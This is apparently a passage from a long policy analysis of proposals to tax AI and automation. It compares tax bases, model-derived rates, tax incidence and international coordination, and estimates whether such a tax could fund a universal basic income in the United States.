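For AI, a government could tax computing instead. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, so a FLOP tax would be fairly easy to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that it would measure arithmetic rather than the amount of work done that a person could have done. If a developer finds a way to generate the same website code with half the arithmetic, the tax halves, though the AI does just as much of a programmer's work.

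Tokens measure the work more directly, but they aren't a standard unit. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the model and the language. A flat charge per token could tax a document in Greek more heavily than the same document in English.

Firms can also move their computing to where the tax doesn't apply. Faivre and Cen expect a charge on outside AI services to push companies toward running AI in-house, and a charge on rented computing to push large firms toward building their own data centers. An excise on the electricity and water that data centers use would cover both cases. That use would be hard to hide, since auditors can read the utility's meter. But meter readings don't separate AI from other computing, such as video streaming, and firms can move their data centers to another country.

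### The AI supplier's sales

Irwin and colleagues account for differences between tokens by taxing the amount charged for them instead of the number used. Under a 10% tax, an AI company that charges $1 for tokens pays the government 10 cents. Their token tax is therefore a sales tax, like the 3% levy that Amodei suggested in 2025. A 20% tax on the call center's $1 million bill would raise $200,000, about a sixth of the lost tax revenue.

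The token tax lacks the advantage over a FLOP tax that Irwin and colleagues claim for it. They write that when a model becomes more efficient, the token tax stays constant because the number of tokens hasn't changed. But the tax is a percentage of the price, so this is true only if the price per token also stays the same. If competition halves the price, the tax halves too.

Much of the paper concerns cheating. An AI company could bill customers for one number of tokens and report a smaller one to the government, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. It could also misstate the hidden tokens that a model generates while working out an answer. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reported counts against their own logs. If that failed, the government would assume average usage for that type of model, much as Norway has taxed oil companies on standard values instead of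 the companies' own figures. As a last resort, the AI company would have to open its systems to auditors. They concede that researchers haven't solved the first two steps, so for now only the audits, the most intrusive step, would work.

Ordinary invoices would help detect underreporting more than the paper acknowledges. The call center wants to deduct the full $1 million from its taxable profit, so its books would contradict a supplier that reported sales of only $600,000. Legal avoidance is the bigger problem. A supplier that sells AI and accounting software together for a single price can attribute most of that price to the accounting software. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing firms according to their own marketing, so that a company that advertises an AI product pays tax as an AI company. This would be easy to check, and companies that exaggerated the role of AI in their products would pay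 more tax. But many companies might stop advertising their products as AI.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy, such as a chatbot sold by one business to another. A call center would owe nothing on the AI service that replaced its entire staff, while a student who pays for a chatbot at home would owe the tax. They take this distinction from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who in *The future of tax policy* separate final services from productive investments because a tax on investment makes everything else more expensive to produce. That reason is reasonable, but the resulting tax doesn't fit Ellison's idea of taxing the work that machines do very well.

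Other proposals have not yet settled on what to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a June 2026 paper, finds that the proposals of 2026 cluster around levies on the use of AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also lists taxes on chips, and cautions that hardware and AI software need separate treatment. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Amodei now talks of taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income, a term the law would have to define.

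### The user's extra profit

A 20% tax on the $4 million that the call center saves raises $800,000, and the firm pays only if automation has made it richer. Faivre and Cen mention two ways to assess such gains. Firms could report the profit they attribute to AI, or the law could require them to put their AI activities in a separate subsidiary.

The call center could calculate its saving because it made the whole change at once. A bank that introduced AI into 40 departments over six years, while interest rates rose and fell, could defend almost any estimate. A firm could also reduce its reported saving by buying the AI from a sister company in a low-tax country. If the sister company charges $4.5 million for the $1 million service, only $500,000 of the saving is left to tax. Auditors know this practice well and would compare the price with what unrelated customers pay.

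Competition reduces the saving that the center keeps, even if it does nothing to avoid the tax. Once other call centers automate, clients will demand lower fees. If the center's annual fees fall from $6 million to $2.5 million, $3.5 million of the saving goes to its clients. The center's profit is then $1.1 million, only $500,000 more than before it automated, and the tax raises $100,000.

The AI supplier may get the gain instead. If only one company sells a good enough service, it can charge $4 million rather than $1 million. A 20% tax on the user's saving then raises $200,000, and the same tax on the supplier's sales raises $800,000, the reverse of the original result. A legislature choosing between these tax bases would have to predict how much AI companies will compete.

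### Value added and profit above a normal return

A tax on value added doesn't require anyone to find the machine's share. When the call center automates, its value added falls from $5.6 million to $4.6 million, and the other $1 million moves to the AI supplier and its suppliers. At 20%, the government collects $1.12 million both before and after.

A firm gains nothing under this tax by relabeling a robot as another kind of machine. Firms would have to cheat in the usual ways, by hiding sales or submitting invoices for purchases they never made. Auditors look for both by matching invoices, since every purchase one firm claims should appear as a sale in another firm's books.

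Some tax specialists have proposed ways to target automation with value-added tax. Chand and colleagues cite Sam Mitha's proposal that businesses track the value AI adds and pay a higher rate on it, which brings back the original problem of measuring that value. Mitha's alternative, a higher rate for firms with high sales per employee, would apply to a fuel wholesaler with ten employees that earns almost nothing on each gallon. A third idea in the survey would stop firms from reclaiming the value-added tax they pay on automation. That would cost the call center $200,000, the same as a tax on the supplier's sales.

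A government could also tax profit above a normal return, which is what investors need to earn for an investment to be worthwhile. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024) suggests a supplemental tax on excess profits. If the call center's original $600,000 was a normal return, the excess is $4 million and the tax raises $800,000. This resembles the tax on the user's saving, but nobody has to prove that AI caused the profit, and it would also apply to an AI supplier that charged $4 million. However, multinational companies can reduce what they owe by moving profits on paper to low-tax countries.

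A tax on value added becomes a tax on excess profit if firms can deduct wages and immediately deduct their investments. Economists call this a cash-flow tax. At a 20% rate, a firm that buys a $100,000 robot saves $20,000 in tax right away. If the normal return is 5% and the robot brings in $105,000 a year later, the firm then pays $21,000, which is worth $20,000 at the time of purchase. The government therefore gains nothing from an investment that earns only the normal return. If the robot brings in $200,000 instead, the firm pays $40,000, and the government gains because this is well above the $21,000 it needs to break even.

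When the call center adopts the AI, its value added minus wages rises from $600,000 to $4.6 million, and a 20% tax on that amount rises from $120,000 to $920,000. The tax grows as machines replace people, without the law having to define a machine.

| What the government taxes at 20% | Revenue at first | Revenue after fees fall to $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, if the old wage still counts |
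| Robots, computing or tokens, by the unit | Depends on the charge and the count | The same |
| AI supplier's sales | $200,000, or zero if business purchases are exempt | $200,000, less if AI gets cheaper |
| User's extra profit | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Value added, center and AI supplier | $1,120,000, as before automation | $420,000, with more from the clients |
| Center's profit above a normal return | $800,000 | $100,000 |

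### New firms, faster workers, foreign models and free ones

A new call center that opened with AI and never employed anyone would escape a tax on lost jobs like de Blasio's. A tax on Oberson's hypothetical salary would cover it, because the assessor estimates what people would have earned for the work. A tax on extra profit would need an industry benchmark, because the new firm has no earlier profits to compare. A value-added tax treats the new firm the same as one that replaced its workers with AI.

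Now suppose the original center keeps all 100 employees, gives them AI and handles twice as many calls. Nobody has lost a job, but the extra calls would have taken 100 more people, so on a strict reading of Oberson's test the firm owes $1 million, as much as if it had fired everyone. If it keeps 50 people and handles as many calls as before, it is accurate to say either that the AI replaced 50 workers or that it made the other 50 twice as productive.

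Statistics can't settle individual cases like these. The IMF's *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024) reviews evidence that machinery tends to complement workers, while software generally replaces them. It cites an estimate of 1.7 for the elasticity of substitution, meaning that when software becomes 10% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 17% more software per unit of labor. That figure is an average over all kinds of software, so an auditor who applied it to a particular program would often be wrong.

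A model that runs abroad escapes a tax on domestic data centers. Irwin and colleagues would therefore charge the tax where the customer is billed, as most countries already do with value-added tax on digital services. This would also give some revenue to countries that have no AI companies. But Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies in a similar way, and they think a group of countries would have to act together. Location matters even more for a tax on profit. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the share of AI intellectual property owned by foreigners determines how much of the gain a country can tax.

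Free open-weight models are the hardest to cover with a tax on AI sales, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers without a seller or a bill. If the call center did this for $300,000 a year in servers and electricity, its saving would grow to $4.7 million, but a tax on the supplier's sales would raise nothing from the model itself. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem and propose research into an international registry of advanced chips. Taxes on value added or profit don't need such extensive surveillance, because the call center still has to report its sales.

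### The IMF's advice against a special tax

The IMF paper reached much the same conclusion about administration in 2024. A government would have to identify the technologies that displace labor, and tax codes don't classify equipment that way. Different rates for similar assets would encourage firms to relabel them, and AI can easily move abroad. IMF staff therefore did not recommend a specific tax on generative AI. They preferred stronger taxes on capital income in general and a review of tax breaks that favor automation. Their figures show that the United States and Germany are among the countries that tax software and computer hardware more lightly than buildings.

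The IMF staff are less opposed to the idea in principle. In their simulations, a temporary tax on automation to fund unemployment benefits makes people better off if losing a job is very costly for workers, and worse off if the costs are modest. They write that the case for taxing AI grows stronger if the disruption is faster and deeper than in earlier waves of automation, which looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did when they wrote the paper. Faster disruption would increase the need for revenue, but it wouldn't make it easier for auditors to tell robots from other machines. The IMF's practical objections therefore still count against any tax that depends on that distinction.

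Oberson's more radical, long-term proposal is to make the AI itself the taxpayer. He points out that companies weren't separate legal persons either until the law made them so, and that taxes on their profits followed. An AI system would qualify if it had autonomy, its own assets, an identity that officials could register, and human control. This would settle who owes the tax but not how much, since even an AI with its own assets would have no income until someone agreed to pay it. Officials would also have to decide whether 250 simultaneous calls involve one taxpayer or 250.

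### Which base fits Ellison's words

Taken literally, Or-El's version of the proposal would tax the robot's own contribution, which nobody can measure once people and machines work together. When a machine takes over a whole job, the closest substitute is the hypothetical salary a person would earn for doing it. Montoro's version would tax value added, which governments can measure but which includes the value of human work.

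Value added minus wages reconciles the two accounts better than any other base. It excludes human pay, as Ellison seems to want, and it grows when machines take over the work. It also includes income from buildings, brands and patents, so a tax on it wouldn't fall only on robots. Neither account reports Ellison mentioning a deduction for wages, though, so he may have meant an ordinary value-added tax.

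His favorite example, the surgical robot, doesn't help. The European Union exempts hospital care from value-added tax, so hospitals there don't charge the tax on operations and can't reclaim what they paid on the robot. They therefore end up paying tax on the robot but not on the surgeon's salary. This effect is accidental, and the amount depends on the robot's price, not on how many operations it performs.

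Even before replacing any of its 100 employees with machines, the call center would pay $1.12 million a year under a 20% tax on value added, but $120,000 if it could subtract wages.

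## Setting the rate and working out who bears it

The 20% in those examples was only a round number. Once a government has chosen a tax base, it needs a reason to charge 2% rather than 20% or 60%. It could reasonably start with the gap between what it now takes from workers and what it takes from machines, because Ellison wants to move the burden from workers to machines.

### What the United States takes from workers and from machines

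The usual source for that gap is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimates effective tax rates, or the share of income actually paid in tax after deductions and credits. The rate on labor was about 25.5% in the 2010s. The rate on equipment and software fell from 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, and the 2017 tax law cut it to about 5%.

The labor figure comes mostly from adding up taxes. Payroll taxes take 15.3% of an ordinary salary, counting the employer's and employee's shares, and income tax took about 10% from people below the top 5% of earners. Acemoglu and colleagues then adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which the government doesn't tax but which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar spent. Acemoglu and colleagues count the other 35 cents as a tax, though no government receives it. Some people also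 lose public support when they take a job, and counting that loss as a tax raises the rate on labor to 33.5%.

To estimate the tax rate on capital, they first divided corporate tax receipts by corporate profits, which gave 17.5% in 2018, compared with an official rate of 21%. They added the tax that shareholders and lenders pay on their returns, and made a similar estimate for businesses whose owners pay the tax personally. Then they allowed for the deduction of interest and for rules that let firms write off machines faster than they wear out. More generous write-offs explain about half of the decline in the tax rate on capital since 2000.

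Congress has since made those write-offs more generous. The 2017 law let firms deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year they bought it, but only until 2022. The deductible share had fallen to 40% by 2025 and was due to reach zero in 2027. The 2025 tax law restored the full deduction permanently. It applies to most property with a useful life of 20 years or less and to certain software, if firms put them into service after January 19, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2025 Tax Act Key Changes for Businesses and Individuals*.

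The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) shows how much difference this makes. A marginal effective tax rate is the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes to tax when the investment only just breaks even, and a negative rate is a subsidy.

| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
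| Research and development | -28.5% | -47.2% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

The figures assume a typical mix of borrowed money and shareholders' money. A corporation that borrows the full price of its equipment has a rate of -21.2%, because it deducts both the interest and the cost of the equipment. The two sets of estimates use different methods, so the difference between the 5% from Acemoglu and colleagues and the 3.3% here is not evidence of a further fall.

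These rates apply only to a machine that is barely worth buying. A robot that earns five times its cost brings its owner a large profit, and the government taxes most of that profit at 21%. Employers deduct wages as well as the cost of machines, so the tax gap between a worker and a robot is the payroll and income tax that the worker owes on the whole salary.

A higher tax rate on the return wouldn't make machines much more expensive either. Suppose $100,000 of software loses 23.4% of its value in a year, the average that Acemoglu and colleagues use, and investors want about 4.2% after tax. The software must bring in roughly $28,100 a year at a 10% tax rate and $29,100, or about 4% more, at 26.65%. That increase could change the decision between a person and a program when their costs are close, but not at the call center, where AI costs a fifth as much as the staff.

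Acemoglu and colleagues consider 26.65% the best tax rate on capital, together with 18.22% on labor. In the studies they rely on, workers and savers respond to taxes about equally strongly, which on its own would suggest similar rates. They favor a lower rate on labor because people who lose a job often earn 5% to 25% less for years afterward, a sign that the economy already has too few good jobs. In their model, moving to these rates raises employment by about 4% and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points.

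The estimate depends heavily on how savers respond. The evidence on this comes largely from wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia over four to eight years. Much of the older theory assumes a far stronger long-run response and concludes that governments should eventually stop taxing capital. ITIF (2020) rejected both the tax-rate comparison and the remedy in a related MIT policy brief, and said that taxing machinery more heavily would significantly reduce wage growth.

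### The argument for leaving machines untaxed

Summers's objection that a robot tax shrinks the economy has a formal counterpart in a 1971 paper. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees, proved that a government with the right set of taxes should never make production wasteful, even if it needs revenue and wants to help the poor.

The proof starts from the fact that people care about the prices they pay and the wages they keep. The government can control both by taxing consumers, whatever prices firms charge each other. Suppose production is wasteful, so the country could make more of everything with the same labor and materials. The government could then pay everyone slightly more, and firms could supply the extra goods people bought by wasting less. Everyone would be better off, so no policy that leaves production wasteful can be the best one.

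A robot tax creates this kind of waste. Suppose a robot can do a job for $30,000 a year that a person does for $35,000, and the person could earn $35,000 elsewhere. A $10,000 tax on the robot makes the firm keep the person, and the country loses $5,000 a year. It would do better to let the firm use the robot and tax what people earn or buy instead. *Optimal Inefficient Production* traces several standard pieces of advice to this theorem, including free trade and the rule against taxing goods that firms buy from one another. That rule doesn't cover goods that households buy, such as a robot vacuum cleaner for the home.

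The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The government can tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate, so that a warehouse packer and an accountant on the same income could owe different amounts.
- Firms are too small to influence market prices.
- Nobody earns profit above a normal return, or else the government collects all of it.
- Producers do no harm to others that the market fails to price.

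Actual income taxes don't meet the first condition, and an AI supplier with few competitors fails the second and probably the third. Where the theorem does hold, it counts against charging firms extra for using machines. It doesn't rule out other taxes Ellison might have meant, such as an ordinary value-added tax, which final consumers bear, or a cash-flow tax, which doesn't burden a machine that only breaks even.

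Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for a country that has already set its taxes on labor and capital correctly. If labor taxes are too high and can't be lowered, they would add a tax of about 10% on automation, so that firms would replace people only where doing so cut costs by more than that. The usual example is the self-checkout machine, which saves a store little and eliminates a cashier's job. In their model, employment rises by 1.14%, but the welfare gain is worth less than 0.1% of consumption, and total output falls slightly. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this overlooks what the cashier could do instead. That is a fair point if the store has other work or the cashier finds a comparable job, but the earnings losses above suggest that many people don't.

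### Taxing robots to protect wages

Most economists who favor a robot tax drop the first assumption. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into two groups. Robots replace those who do routine work and make the others more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only what people earn, not what kind of work they can do.

Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $60. The routine worker needs 40 hours to earn $800 a week, and the engineer needs a little over 13. If the government pays a generous supplement to everyone who earns $800 a week, some engineers will cut their hours to collect it. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, say to $22 and $55. The engineer must then work about 14.5 hours to earn $800, which makes cutting hours slightly less attractive and lets the government pay a slightly larger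 supplement.

In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, then falls to zero as workers who can no longer change occupation retire. Rebelo and colleagues reject Gates's argument that the tax is needed to replace lost wage taxes, because automation raises output and total tax revenue in their model.

The model's weak point is how it divides workers, which suits welding robots better than AI that writes software, because that AI competes with some of the best-paid employees. By the model's logic, taxing a machine that mainly replaced engineers would raise engineers' pay, so the government might do better to subsidize the machine.

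Costinot and Werning (2022) show in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the right tax on robots can be calculated from how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, without knowing which workers robots replace or how production works. If robots hurt low earners most, taxing robots raises low wages before any income tax is applied. Costinot and Werning call this predistribution.

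Their evidence on wages comes from industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT News article, gives their published result as a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning says in the article that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

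The highest of those rates comes to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot, paid once. The payroll taxes on 3.3 workers who earn $50,000 each come to about $25,000 every year. A tax of this size can change wages slightly, but it can't replace those payroll taxes if the workers stay unemployed.

Jacquet and Lehmann raise the same doubt about applying the Diamond-Mirrlees theorem to competition and trade policy, which also change what people earn before tax. So the case for some departure from the theorem is fairly solid, but a large departure needs a separate argument.

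### Taxing the customers lost through layoffs

By far the highest rate comes from the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which considers a different problem. Employees are also customers. When a firm lays people off, it keeps the whole saving on wages, but most of the spending that disappears would have gone to other firms.

The model has a number of identical firms, N, which all choose how much of their work to automate. Workers earn a wage w and spend a share λ of it on the industry's products. A share η of the pay that laid-off workers lose comes back through new jobs or public support. The tax that corrects the problem, for each job automated, is

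tax = λ × (1 − η) × w × (1 − 1/N)

Their illustrative values are one half for λ and 30% for η. A worker on $50,000 who is laid off therefore loses $35,000, and the industry loses $17,500 in sales. With ten firms, the one that automated the job loses $1,750 of those sales and its nine competitors lose the other $15,750, which is the amount of the tax. As the number of firms grows, the tax approaches $17,500, or 35% of the wage. A monopolist would owe nothing because it bears the whole loss itself.

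If AI costs 30% as much as a worker and there are many firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they could agree on a level, and they lose money by doing so. An agreement wouldn't last, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do.

A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still wants the largest profit available. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, since it supports spending whether or not the firm lays anyone off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present both results as failures, but they favor Ellison's plan, which needs the robots to keep working while the government collects the money.

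The 35% deserves caution because neither of the values behind it is an estimate, and the basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half of their wage savings on those products, they would fully replace the lost sales and there would be no reason for the tax. There would also be no reason for it if laid-off workers found equally good jobs, and if they found better ones, the formula would give a subsidy. The model also has only one industry and no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending fell.

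Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the effect may still be too small to detect. They suggest looking for falling profits in industries that are laying off many people, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. Customer support is one industry they suggest checking.

### Owners, customers, workers and landowners

Whichever of these rates is chosen, the people with the fewest alternatives usually bear most of the tax, no matter who sends the payment. The call center shows how much who bears the tax can vary. Suppose the government taxes the sales of the center's AI supplier at 20%, with no exemption for business customers.

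If the supplier has no serious competitor, it already charges the most it can without losing customers, $4 million in the earlier example. It can't raise the price, and serving one more customer costs it little, so it pays the $800,000 out of its profit and its shareholders bear the tax. Those who hold shares when the tax is announced bear most of it, because the share price falls at once and later buyers pay less.

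If many suppliers compete and their $1 million price barely covers their costs, a $200,000 tax forces them to raise the price or go out of business. The call center has few alternatives to paying more. Faivre and Cen think that companies that use AI only as a tool are unlikely to build their own, because it costs too much. Competing call centers face the same increase, so they all charge their clients more. The banks and airlines that hired them pass the increase on to their own customers, so a tax meant for the owners of AI works like a small sales tax.

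The tax can help or hurt workers. It saves jobs or raises wages where a person and a machine cost nearly the same. But where people need machines to do their work, it leads to fewer or older machines, lower productivity and eventually lower pay. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of American counties in which workers bore 35% of the corporate tax. In another study, counties that benefited more from early write-offs had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment, with no change in wages.

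The second result is evidence against the view that tax breaks for machines destroy jobs, but it isn't decisive, because some of the new jobs may have moved from a neighboring county. Both studies also cover ordinary equipment, which usually needs people to run it. If AI does a job alone, a tax that discourages its use doesn't leave any remaining worker with worse tools.

Landowners bear a tax when a business depends on a particular place. Suppose a developer would pay $10 million for a data center site with cheap electricity, and the state then introduces a tax that will cost the developer $3 million over the data center's life. If similar sites are available in a state without the tax, the developer will offer only $7 million. The owner will probably accept, as long as nobody else offers more. The landowner then bears the tax through the lower price, even though the developer makes the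 yearly payments.

### When machines and computing can move

The developer can choose between countries as well as states. Suppose investors can earn 5% after tax anywhere in the world. A country that takes 20% of the return on machines must offer them 6.25% before tax, and projects that earn less will go elsewhere. The investors still get their 5%, so the cost of the tax falls on the people and land that stay behind. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that in the extreme case where capital responds without limit, workers bear the entire tax.

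Computing is closer to that extreme than factories are, since a call center's customers won't notice whether its AI runs in Ohio or Norway. This mobility is a problem for a tax on data centers, but not for one charged where the customer is billed. If a foreign supplier already charges as much as it can, it would have to pay such a tax out of profit. A country with no AI industry could then collect money from foreign shareholders, which a tax on machines within its borders would not do.

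Customers can also take their business abroad. If American call centers pay a tax for each job they automate, an American bank can hire an automated call center in another country instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border adjustment, like those some governments use for carbon. The bank would pay the tax on the imported service, and American call centers would get the tax refunded on services they sold abroad.

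Taxing imports is routine under a value-added tax, because the government only needs to know the import's price. To tax automated jobs, it would need to know how many people the foreign firm would have employed without AI. If auditors can't establish that number for a domestic company, they won't be able to for a foreign one.

International coordination would in principle solve much of this. If every country charged the same rate, companies would save no tax by moving, and governments would not have to keep rates low to avoid losing investment. Coordination would also help poorer countries, which have the least power to tax a large foreign company on their own.

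But the more countries join, the more a country gains by staying out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same pattern among firms. If six out of ten agree to limit automation, they still ignore the 40% of the lost sales that falls on the other four, and every member has a reason to cheat. Governments have one precedent, the 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies that more than 130 countries and territories agreed on in 2021. In June 2025, however, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules.

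That exemption is a bad sign for a tax on AI, since many of the most important AI companies are American. A common rate also wouldn't ensure that companies pay it. A country can agree to 20% and then offer a full write-off, a research credit or cheap electricity, and the American figures show how far such provisions can push what companies pay below the official rate. Governments would have to agree on deductions too, and on whether the revenue goes to the country where the customers are or the one where the company is based.

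### A rate large enough for Ellison

The tax on the call center, which replaced 100 people earning $50,000 a year each with an AI service costing $1 million a year, varies widely between models. The figures below apply each model's rate to that service, although most of the rates were meant for robots and equipment. For comparison, the federal government could lose up to about $1.15 million a year in taxes on the old wages.

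| Model | Purpose of the tax | Rate | Call center's yearly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | Raise low wages | 1% to 3.7% of the machine's value | $10,000 to $37,000 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Help routine workers | 5.1% at first | $51,000 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Offset high taxes on labor | 10.15% | $101,500 at most |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Make firms pay for lost sales | 35% of the wage replaced | $1,750,000 |

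Acemoglu and colleagues aim their tax at machines that save very little, so the call center might owe nothing. Only the last rate would cover the lost revenue, and it would leave $600,000 over, or $6,000 for each person who lost a job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would spend the money on retraining and wage insurance for those people rather than on a payment to everyone.

Ellison's idea, read literally, requires much more. Acemoglu and colleagues calibrate their model to an economy in which $56 of every $100 of output goes to workers, $18 replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and the remaining $26 goes to owners of capital. At their tax rates for the 2010s, taxes on labor raise about $14.30 and taxes on capital $2.60. To abolish the tax on labor and still collect the same $16.90, the government would have to take 65% of the income from capital. That rate includes nothing for a universal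 income, and it assumes that nobody invests less or moves money abroad.

The required rate falls as machines take over more of the work. If workers received $30 of every $100 and owners $52, a rate of about 32% would raise the same amount. Ellison's swap would therefore be easier to fund in the economy he predicts, where owners receive more of the income, than it is today.

None of the models was built for that economy. Costinot and Werning's rates are based on the effects of factory robots two or three decades ago, and a formula based on small changes can't show what happens when most wages disappear. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the tax falls to zero because young people can choose a non-routine occupation before they start work. That reason no longer holds if AI can do non-routine work too.

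The low rates are still a reason for caution about taxes that change how firms produce. The waste from such a tax grows roughly with the square of the rate, so raising the rate from 5% to 50% multiplies the waste by about a hundred. A small tax on robots does little damage even if economists' reasons for it are wrong, but one large enough to finance a government could do a great deal of damage.

That warning doesn't apply to a tax on profit above a normal return. Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can take all such profit. Costinot and Werning leave it out of their main model, but add in a footnote that if the first owners of robots make windfall gains, the best policy might tax those gains at close to 100%. In practice, governments would have to set a much lower rate, because investors won't take risks if they expect to lose all their gains, and multinationals can shift profits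 abroad.

Up to that point, the type of tax matters more than the rate. A 65% tax on the $4 million that the call center saves would raise $2.6 million and leave the firm $1.4 million better off for automating. A charge of $41,000 for each job replaced would come to $4.1 million, which is more than the firm would save, so it would keep its staff.

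## Estimating whether the tax could pay for a universal income

Even if a call center still gains from automating after paying the tax, the tax could raise too little to support a whole country. The United States is a convenient test case. Read literally, Ellison's proposal requires the new tax to replace the revenue from labor taxes as well as pay for the universal income.

### What the government raises from work

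The United States has about 340 million people. Its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, was about $31 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that a year later it was growing at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation. That puts GDP at roughly $33 trillion now, or $97,000 per person.

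The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Payroll taxes brought in about $1.75 trillion, the individual income tax about $2.7 trillion and the tax on corporate profits about $450 billion. The individual income tax covers interest, dividends and business profits as well as wages, but wages make up roughly two thirds of the income people report. If wages also account for two thirds of the income tax, taxes on work raise about $3.5 trillion, or two thirds of all federal revenue.

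This estimate is probably low because receipts have likely grown since then and most states tax wages too. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still uses the 25.5% effective tax rate on labor from Acemoglu and colleagues. That rate would give $4.7 trillion if workers receive 56% of GDP. But it includes the value that workers lose on employer benefits, so part of the difference is not money that any government collects.

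### The rate that each payment requires

The rate needed to pay for the income alone is

required rate = (payment × population) ÷ (machine share × GDP)

The machine share is the part of GDP that owners earn from machine labor. Replacing the labor taxes adds $3.5 trillion to the numerator.

Paying every person $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. The payment would match the $1,000 a month that Yang promised adults, but would also go to children. It would not be a high income, since the federal poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000. Paying $50,000 would come closer to Ellison's phrase and would cost $17 trillion, just over half of current GDP.

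The machine shares below are invented to illustrate the formula, and they are not forecasts.

| GDP and machine share | $12,000 each | The same, plus lost labor taxes | $50,000 each | The same, plus lost labor taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 trillion, 30% | 41% | 77% | 172% | 207% |
| $33 trillion, 60% | 21% | 38% | 86% | 104% |
| $66 trillion, 60% | 10% | 19% | 43% | 52% |

A rate above 100% means that machine income is too small to fund the payments, even if the government takes all of it. If machines produced 30% of today's GDP, taxing all of that income would give each person about $29,000 a year, or about $19,000 if the government first used some of the money to replace its labor taxes.

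Even 30% is a high estimate, because the owners of all capital, including buildings, land and patents, keep only about 26% of output, according to figures from Acemoglu and colleagues. The first row therefore uses today's GDP but assumes that machines already do far more of the work than they do now.

The rates in the last row look affordable, especially for the smaller payment, because they assume that GDP doubles while the payment and the rest of the budget stay the same. People who live on the payment would then fall behind everyone else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggests tying it to total output or total capital. If Congress did that, the payment would rise from $12,000 to $24,000 as GDP doubled. If other public spending doubled too, the government would need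 the rates in the middle row, so growth alone would not make the scheme easier to fund.

At recent growth rates, the economy would also take about 16 to 32 years to double. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, and 2.2% in the quarter before.

Recent growth in corporate profits gives some sense of how much new money there is to tax. The annual rate of profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third. If AI had caused the entire increase, which is very unlikely, and the government had taken all of it and divided it equally, each person would have received $1,735 a year. Taxing the increase at the ordinary 21% corporate rate would have provided $364 each.

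A tax on AI sales has an even smaller base. If AI companies sold $1 trillion of services a year to American customers, the 3% tax that Amodei suggested in 2025 would raise $30 billion, or $88 per person. The same rate would pay everyone $12,000 only if annual sales reached $136 trillion, about four times American GDP. Amodei did not say that 3% would pay for a full basic income.

Congress could lower the cost by letting the payment replace part of existing benefits. About 70 million people receive Social Security. If the new payment replaced the first $12,000 of each person's benefit, it would save up to $840 billion, and the 41% in the first row would fall to about 33%. Limiting the payment to adults would save more, and a negative income tax would have a lower stated cost. None of these changes would make $50,000 per person affordable with a 30% machine share.

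### Ellison's robot-built house

In the formula, the machine share grows when machines do more work. Ellison's example gives a reason to doubt that. In Or-El's account, Ellison asked his audience to suppose that robots build an entire house. If labor is 80% of the cost, he reasoned, the cost can fall by 80%. The seller would still make a profit, but the price would no longer be several times the cost of the materials.

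American builders' figures don't support a saving that large. In the National Association of Home Builders' 2024 survey, construction, including labor and materials, made up about 64% of the price of an average new single-family house. The lot was about 14%, the builder's profit was 11%, and most of the rest was overhead, financing and sales costs. The survey doesn't separate labor from materials, but even if labor were 80% of construction costs, it would be only about half of the price. If it were half of construction costs, robots that worked for free would make the house about a third cheaper.

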